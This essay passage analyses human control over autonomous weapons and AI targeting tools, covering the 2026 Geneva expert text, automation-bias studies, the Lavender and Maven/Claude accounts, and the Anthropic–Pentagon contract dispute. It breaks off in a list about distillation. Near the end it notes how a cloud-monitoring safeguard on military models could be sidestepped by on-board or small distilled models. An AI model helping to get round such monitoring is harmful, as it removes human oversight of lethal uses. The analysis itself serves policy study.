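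Many people will find this too permissive, because nobody can list in advance every reason to call off an attack, and someone who can still intervene is the best protection against the reasons that were left out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also have to say whose reasons count, since a weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of an army that wants to drive out a population. They exclude this case by requiring *moral* reasons, but then people who disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify will also disagree about whether a given weapon is under control.

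The tracking condition concerns behaviour, so a machine that perfectly imitated a decent soldier could meet it without understanding anything. The tracing condition instead requires a person to have understanding. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control.

### What states agreed in Geneva

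States negotiated more concrete measures. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained five, and delegations changed the text several times before adopting the final report in September 2026.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assessment by a human | A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | The final text omits ethics |
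| Limits on the operation | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Changes of mission | No significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use | The chair adopted "material" in place of vaguer terms such as "substantially" |
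| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation, or a combination | Still in the draft on 1 September |
| Military targets | A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | The limit to military objects had gone by July |

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) set out the first four measures as they stood three days before the talks ended, and urged states to keep them. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch presented the adopted report a week later and said that it requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

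In practice, human control comes mostly from the limits on the operation. An officer who restricts an attack to one stretch of desert for twenty minutes removes most of the situations in which the weapon would need judgement it doesn't have. Limiting the number of attacks also contains the damage from faults that nobody noticed. If a drone wrongly classifies every blue van as a military vehicle, a limit of two attacks prevents it from destroying more than two of them.

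A deactivation requirement is a weak safeguard if a timer alone can satisfy it. The December draft joined the options with "and/or", so a weapon that self-destructs after two hours could qualify even if nobody can contact it. The timer would stop the weapon from attacking a week later, but it wouldn't protect a bus that arrives after forty minutes.

The rule on changes of mission prevents a weapon from giving itself a new task. For example, a drone assigned to attack radars must not learn in flight to attack radio masts too. But the rule doesn't ensure that the original task is a good one, and a drone can strike the wrong radar without changing any parameter.

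The draft said that states "should" take all five measures. It used firmer language for the general principle, saying that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. According to Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted text, states then narrowed the scope to IHL alone, which leaves out the human rights law that governs policing. They also removed references to the weapons' design and development.

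The July draft set technical requirements for control, under which the weapons' operation had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch says the final text has none of these terms, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. The ICRC considered predictability and reliability, together with realistic testing, essential to meaningful human control. An officer can hardly foresee what an unpredictable weapon will do, so deleting the predictability requirement directly affects the tracing condition.

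The final text keeps the idea that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding "is difficult to ensure", so he had changed the draft to ensure only that these things *can* be understood. An army could meet that requirement by providing a clear manual, even if none of its officers had read it.

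The word order seems to have changed as well. In presenting the adopted report, in den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked on 1 September for the word to apply to both. The difference matters because a guidance computer also controls a weapon, so "control" alone does not have to mean human control.

### Turkey's and Russia's readings

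According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day of the talks that, in its interpretation, the references to control and human judgement add nothing to existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads the rule on changes of mission as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand.

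Much of this follows from the text. Requiring constant direct control would ban every weapon that meets the group's definition, and the group didn't adopt such a ban. Turkey's claim that the text adds nothing to the law is a more serious problem for the text. If Turkey is right, an officer who complies with IHL in some other way can ignore the list of measures.

Russia told the committee preparing the review conference that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". Under this approach, a government could count a single signature at the start of a campaign as control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for objecting. Austria warned the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the application of international law. After the November conference, Anews'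 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts have two years to develop an instrument from these elements and recommend whether it should be binding.

None of the measures applies to software that only recommends targets, because such software falls outside the Geneva definition. Governments often cite a person's approval of each attack as proof of control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that this approval may not be enough, because AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

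### A hundred nominations an hour

Suppose a program nominates 100 targets an hour and three officers split the reviews. If nobody takes a break, they have 10,800 seconds in total, or 108 seconds per target. If two officers have to agree on every target, each has 54 seconds per target.

In 108 seconds an officer can check that the coordinates match the building in the picture and that the building isn't on a list of protected sites. She can't find out who lives there, read the intercepted messages that led to the nomination, or wait to see whether children come out. Most nominations get less than the average time, because some take longer. If ten of the 100 look doubtful and the officers spend ten minutes on each, they have 53 seconds for each of the other 90. To give all 100 nominations ten minutes, the army would need 17 reviewers.

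Short reviews aren't always careless. If analysts have studied an airfield for years, the officer who approves the attack may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. The total amount of human checking matters, as do how recent it is and whether the person approving can see its results. The calculation is most worrying when the program generates target nominations during the war and the 108-second review is the only human check.

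A more accurate program doesn't necessarily make review easier. If 90 of the 100 nominations each hour are sound, an officer who approves everything will learn that checking is mostly a waste of time. She will also approve ten bad strikes an hour. Even if reviewers catch four of the ten, six go ahead. Slowing the program down or hiring more reviewers is usually feasible, so it is part of the duty to take precautions.

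### What experiments on automation bias found

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such output without adequate checking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, first in aviation.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect. The others had only the instruments, which were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

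The first result is like a reviewer checking only what the program marked and overlooking the ambulance it missed. The second is like a reviewer approving a bad nomination despite evidence against it. Expertise doesn't fully protect people from these errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 scans.

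| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared good suggestions with bad ones but didn't test the radiologists without the AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better overall unaided. But they were specialists reading a familiar kind of image in safety, and people supervising a weapon may not have those advantages.

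Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries classified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, which levelled off among people who knew the most. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course.

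A later experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives some support to the case for making named officers answer for strikes. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

These experiments show that a person's presence doesn't reliably correct a machine's errors, but they didn't measure how often officers approve wrongful attacks. Most of the participants weren't soldiers, and nobody died if they were wrong. An army could measure its own error rate by mixing nominations it knows to be wrong into the real ones and counting how many its reviewers approve. Someone would then remove those before they led to an attack. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary suitcases.

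Under the December draft, states "should" prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This recommendation covers autonomous weapons but not the programs that give a human reviewer the names of possible targets, where the bias probably matters most.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of such a program concerns Gaza. For *"Lavender"*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said a system called Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

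According to these officers, a manual check of several hundred cases early in the war found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and the army then allowed personnel to adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The officers also said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior militant and often attacked the men in their homes.

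At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have had no real connection to the armed groups. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The interviewees said the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that the target was male would not catch most of these errors.

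The Israeli army disputes the central claim and told journalists that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that attacking it is allowed under international law and the army's own directives.

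Those directives may well exist even if some officers spent 20 seconds on a name. The army's denial is mostly about what the software is and what the army's rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure. But the reported review times are serious allegations rather than established facts, because there were only six officers, all anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the software or the records of its use. Logs of how long each reviewer had a file open and how many nominations each rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

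If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender fails both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. A civil defence worker's job is a decisive reason not to kill him, but a 20-second check of his sex couldn't take it into account. The tracing condition fails if the reviewers didn't know why the system had scored a person highly, unless someone above them understood its errors well enough to answer for them. According to the officers, somebody knew of the 10% error rate and accepted it, and that person would be a better candidate for responsibility than the officer who made the 20-second check.

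### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The American counterpart is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 as a project to detect objects in drone footage. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff move from a detection to a planned strike. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one American targeting officer could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the officer has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

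Palantir later built Anthropic's Claude into the system. In March 2026, days into the war with Iran, the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military was using the model while Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly disputing the terms of its use.

An earlier perception model in Maven might mark a shape as a launcher. A language model can also summarise the intelligence about the launcher and give reasons for ranking it above a radar station. The ranking influences officers even if they make every final decision, because they will consider the targets at the bottom last or not at all. Officers may also find a well-written reason more persuasive than a score of 0.9, although research on introspection suggests that a model's explanation is weak evidence of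 what produced its answer. Models' answers to military questions often change when someone asks the same question again, and a ranking that changes when the intelligence has not is not reliably based on that intelligence.

The pace of the war makes these concerns urgent but doesn't show that officers reviewed the targets badly. The American military had prepared for a war with Iran for decades, so analysts had presumably examined many of the targets long before Maven ranked them. Nobody outside the military knows how many targets were new, how long officers spent on each, or how often they rejected a suggestion.

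### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the *New York Times*, a preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated targeting data that still showed the building as part of the base.

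No public evidence establishes that an AI system nominated the school, ranked it or had any other role in the strike. Many people suspected Maven or Claude because the military was using both at great speed that day. The reported cause, an old entry in a database, could have led to the strike without AI. But a program could also have copied the entry into a list of targets, and an officer could have approved it in seconds. To settle the question, investigators would have to publish where the coordinates came from, which software handled them, and who checked them and when.

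If the preliminary finding is right, more time alone might not have saved the children. An officer with an hour to check the nomination would have repeated the mistake if she had compared it only with the database it came from. She would have needed an independent source, such as a recent satellite image showing a school separated from the base, and the authority to take the building off the list.

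## The limits that states and developers have set

An officer who wants to take a building off a target list needs rules that support her decision. Such rules can come from a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, from existing law and military regulations, or from a contract in which a software supplier forbids certain uses. In 2026 governments argued over a treaty in Geneva, while the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a contract. The American government took much the same position in both disputes, that an army should be free to do whatever existing law allows.

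### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a treaty attached to the convention. According to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the protocol would have banned specified categories of autonomous weapons, restricted the development and use of others, and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

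The seven countries wanted a draft within a year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted guidelines instead of a treaty, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

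| | Time for the work | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| The seven countries | 25 days of negotiations, with a draft in 2027 | A protocol |
| Schialer | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A protocol |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Agreed on 21 November | Two years | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

Supporters of a treaty think delay helps their opponents. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged governments in a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told the September preparatory meeting that only work towards a definite result, not more discussion, would settle what the experts had left open.

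Campaigners also worry about who will buy the weapons. WGCU describes a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater, carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. Existing law already forbids such a massacre, but a treaty might make the drones rarer if it stopped governments from developing and selling weapons that select people as targets.

### The case for existing law

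Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition. According to Al Bayan, which cites Reuters, they argued that existing international humanitarian law is enough to regulate the weapons. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that they mainly objected to making a future instrument binding. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions or prohibitions.

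Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists India with these three among the states that had repeatedly blocked treaty talks. India gave other reasons at the September meeting, saying that states face different security realities, that the technology is changing quickly, and that rules should neither stigmatise it nor impede legitimate research.

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. The rule against attacking a hospital applies whether a pilot or a drone carries out the attack. A new rule written for the drones of 2026 may suit those of 2036 poorly. And a government at war may fear that its enemy would ignore a ban that it obeyed itself.

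The American position has a weakness, though. At the September meeting, the American delegation said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed several years of further sessions, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. If experts need years to establish what the law requires, an officer using such a weapon today can hardly be sure of it. This is a reason to clarify the law, which the United States says it wants, but until that happens, the claim that existing law is enough is less reassuring.

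A treaty that only restated existing law would require these governments to give up little. A ban on weapons that target people would restrict them most, because it would prohibit some attacks that are now lawful, such as sending a drone after armed soldiers in an empty trench. The opposing sides therefore disagree about whether some currently lawful attacks should become unlawful, as well as about legal form.

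### How a few states stopped the majority

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference ended, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. According to Løvold, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against an earlier resolution, which the full Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States and Israel had therefore become more open in their opposition, although the two resolutions asked for different things.

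Fewer governments support a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. It calls for "an instrument" without specifying a binding one, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. About 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time at the November conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. By September, 76 had said they were ready to negotiate. Human Rights Watch noted that 70 of these were CCW parties, which is a majority of the convention's 128.

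But under the CCW's consensus rule, a single party can block a majority. The convention has produced new law under this rule, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. The rule's one advantage is that it gives the armies that build these weapons a reason to stay in the talks. South Africa and South Korea disagreed about how quickly to proceed, but both warned in September against moving the work to another forum because they feared this would split it.

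Russia also used the rule on procedural matters. When the conference opened on 16 November, its delegation objected to the agenda and demanded that the European Union and other observers speak only in one session at the end of the week, according to Al Bayan. The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the opening session soon after it began. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that these disputes had also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

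### What the parties agreed on 21 November

Shortly after four on Saturday morning, Thöni announced an agreement. Nakamitsu described it as "a mandate for high contracting parties to elaborate within two years". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio, Thöni said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The article gives the replacement as "develop", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives it as "elaborate". Under either wording, the parties will write an instrument but have not promised to make it law.

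The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The experts have now moved from listing what an instrument might contain to drafting one, and they must also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called the new mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

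The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to go on talking. His complaint is a little unfair, because states will find it harder to hide their disagreements in a draft treaty than in a general debate. But the postponement gives the objecting states two chances to weaken the text. They can demand softer wording in exchange for making it binding, then refuse to make it binding in 2028 anyway. Governments that want a treaty may therefore have to decide how much content they would give up for a binding text before they know whether they can get one.

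### What the experts' text left out

The conference received the final report that the experts adopted in September. The report states that international humanitarian law applies and restricts weapons that can't comply with it. It omits both of the Red Cross's rules, which would ban weapons that target people and restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Stop Killer Robots had complained in August that the draft did not address weapons that target people.

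Deleting the references to design and development also matters, because a weapon's makers determine much of what it will strike. An army can choose a safer area or a shorter attack, but neither choice removes a bias in the weapon's perception model. The chair said the report still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. France nevertheless told the September meeting that experts had more work to do on testing and evaluation, legal reviews of modified weapons, and making accountability work in practice. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control.

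Austria blamed a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute. Those changes need not be final, because the experts asked the conference to endorse their text without prejudice to later discussions, and Switzerland wants to discuss the missing elements again. However, the delegations that removed those elements will still be able to veto their return.

### Ways round the consensus rule

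Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference opens to every state. The 70 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would, in theory, be enough. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route.

Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could probably convene a conference to negotiate a protocol, but opponents could attend and block its adoption.

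States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did in the 1990s with the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined that convention, but WGCU notes that it still stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, so a treaty may influence states that reject it. That influence has limits, since the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than mines, which anyone can recognise. An autonomous drone may differ from other drones only in its software, and some autonomous weapons protect ships' crews from missiles.

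### American rules and American assurances

Without a treaty, much depends on how each military regulates itself. The United States has unusually detailed public rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

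Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that developers have tested the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews, including some that defend ships and bases under human supervision. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

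The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. It is also the department's own policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In it, he said that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where a model does something its users didn't intend. He told officials to write the phrase "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute.

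People disagree about how much protection this removed. The memorandum didn't repeal Directive 3000.09, and a contract OpenAI signed seven weeks later still cites it. But the directive isn't a statute, so the board could arguably waive parts of it under the memorandum's wording. The clearest change is for suppliers, who give up the right to forbid uses the law permits if they accept "any lawful use".

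Officials have said repeatedly that people remain in charge. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In March, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Both men described the military's practice or intentions. The directive permits more than that, and nobody outside the military can enforce a spokesman's statement.

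### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic began supplying Claude to the American military in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February 2026 that the military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The company's refusal therefore didn't cover Claude's work in Maven, where it reportedly suggested and ranked targets for officers to approve, and its limit matched the one in the Geneva definition.

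The Pentagon set a deadline of the following day. According to Amodei, it threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier from military systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force the company to remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

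Anthropic kept its exceptions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and a formal letter followed in early March. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the designation to an American company.

### Unreliable for now, or wrong in itself?

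Amodei's statement clearly supports the view that Anthropic refused on autonomous weapons because Claude makes too many mistakes, rather than because it thinks machines should never select human targets. Better models will remove the first objection but not the second. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that "today" the best AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. He had also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought the weapons inherently wrong.

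Amodei also wrote in the statement that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. A better model might supply some of that judgement, but for oversight an army would still need inspectors, test results that someone independent can check, and officers with the authority to withdraw a weapon.

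Amodei had given a deeper reason a month earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He feared that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who depends on them has to take that into account. More reliable drones would increase this danger because they would be more likely to carry out an unlawful order. Amodei accepted that democracies might need these weapons, but he treated the danger as a reason for safeguards on them.

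Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance rests much more on principle, and better models would strengthen it. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that a government might lawfully obtain scattered pieces of data about people's movements and associations, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with them.

Anthropic's refusal to power autonomous weapons could lapse if models became reliable and the government accepted oversight, and Anthropic would presumably judge whether both conditions had been met. Its position differs from that of the Red Cross, which would keep autonomous weapons that target people illegal even if they outperformed soldiers in tests, and from that of the Holy See, which rests on human dignity.

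### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the designation under one statute and against the order to federal agencies. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment.

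On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. By mid-April 2026, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies could keep using Claude.

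These were interim orders in cases about the government's power to penalise a supplier. Neither court was deciding whether a model should select targets. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy from a company that sets fewer conditions.

### Should a supplier or a government decide?

Defenders of the Pentagon's position argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, within the law. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass a statute or cut off money, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Manufacturers of fighter aircraft don't choose which targets their planes bomb. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, an officer may have to ask a company's lawyers whether a mission counts as an exception, perhaps during a missile attack. Another company might also impose worse values on the armed forces later.

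The argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual missions. It is weaker against one that states in advance what it won't sell, because the buyer can then go elsewhere. A manufacturer may also know that its product will fail in the conditions where the buyer plans to use it. An engine maker that warns that its engine will stall above a certain altitude would not be accused of usurping the government's role. Anthropic's claim about reliability is the same kind of warning, although the company can't demonstrate it as clearly as an engine maker could.

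"Lawful use" also gives elected politicians less of a role than the argument suggests. Congress has passed no general law on when a machine may select a human target, so the limit comes largely from the law of war as the executive interprets it and a directive it can rewrite. Someone who cares about democratic control should want Congress to set the limit, but Congress's failure to do so doesn't give a company a better claim to decide for everyone.

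Even the best contract would be a poor substitute for public rules. It covers only one company's product, the parties can renegotiate it in private, and the people a weapon might kill have no say in it and usually no right to enforce it.

### The terms other developers accepted

Within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon to supply models for classified work. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

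The clause prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, though OpenAI presented it as a firm limit. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the clause may leave considerable room for strikes that no one has individually approved. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. If that reading is right, the contract would preserve those limits even if the directive were later weakened, but it would not add stricter ones.

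Other developers had already been loosening their terms. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models, whose terms had excluded military use, to American defence agencies and contractors. Google had promised in 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Each company still had conditions of use, but a government that disliked one supplier's terms now had more alternatives.

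OpenAI relied more on a technical safeguard than on the wording of the contract. It would run the models only in the cloud, where its own safety software and staff could monitor them, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This makes it difficult to put OpenAI's model inside a drone that loses its radio link. But the safeguard doesn't stop a model in the cloud from drawing up a target profile for a drone that carries a different model, and it doesn't cover capable models small enough to run without the cloud.

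## How distillation puts capable models on small devices

Small models can now do much of what only large ones could do a few years ago, partly because of *distillation*, in which developers train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Once people run a model on their own laptops, the company that made it can't monitor how they use it or cut them off. Some people fear that capable small models will let armed groups build weapons that until recently only a few armies could build.

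### Learning from the teacher's near misses

Three researchers at Google named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A trained teacher model assigns a probability to every label, so its output for a photograph of a dog shows what else the animal resembles, which the label "dog" alone does not. In the paper's example, a teacher given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one many times higher than it assigns "carrot". A student model that learns these ratios learns which things the teacher treats as similar, and that helps it with pictures it wasn't trained on.

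A good teacher is usually so confident that its probabilities for the wrong labels are close to zero and hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise a setting called the *temperature*, T. The teacher first gives each label a score, and the probability of a label is then

exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all labels

T is normally 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher that has only three labels processes a photo of a dog:

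| Label | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Wolf | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

(The columns add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) "Dog" dominates at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 the fact that the animal looks more like a wolf than a teapot has much more influence on what the student learns.

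The student processes the same photo at the same temperature. Training then adjusts its parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The loss combines a comparison with the teacher's softened probabilities and a comparison with the true label:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + w × H(true label, student at 1)

H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives less probability to the labels that are most probable in its target. If the true label is "dog" and the student gives it a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy with the true label is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 0.9 it is about 0.11. The factor T² compensates for the teacher's weaker influence on training at higher temperatures. The weight w is usually small, but the true labels still help, because a small student can't match its teacher exactly and does better if its errors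 lean towards the right answer. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

In the first experiment, a large "teacher" network misread 67 of 10,000 handwritten digits. A smaller "student" network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned from the teacher. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when processing other digits. A student can pick up a teacher's mistakes in the same way, including mistakes that nobody has noticed.

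Companies that sell access to language models usually don't reveal the full output probabilities. A developer who distils another company's model therefore tends to train the student on the text of that model's answers. Text contains less information per example than the probabilities do, so the student needs many examples.

### Pruning and quantisation

People often confuse distillation with two other ways of shrinking models. *Pruning* removes parameters that contribute little to a model's output. *Quantisation* keeps the parameters but rounds them, so each takes up fewer bits of memory. Both shrink a finished model, usually with some loss of accuracy, whereas distillation trains a separate model that may have a completely different structure. Developers often distil a model and then quantise the student.

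Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each needs 14 GB. At 4 bits each, it needs 3.5 GB, which fits on many phones, although running the model takes some additional memory. A perception model may have only 10 million parameters, which take up 10 MB at 8 bits each, and could fit on a small device even without compression.

### The proliferation argument

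The fear about distillation depends on four claims:

1. Small models are now good enough to guide a weapon to its target.
2. They are good enough because developers distilled them from large models.
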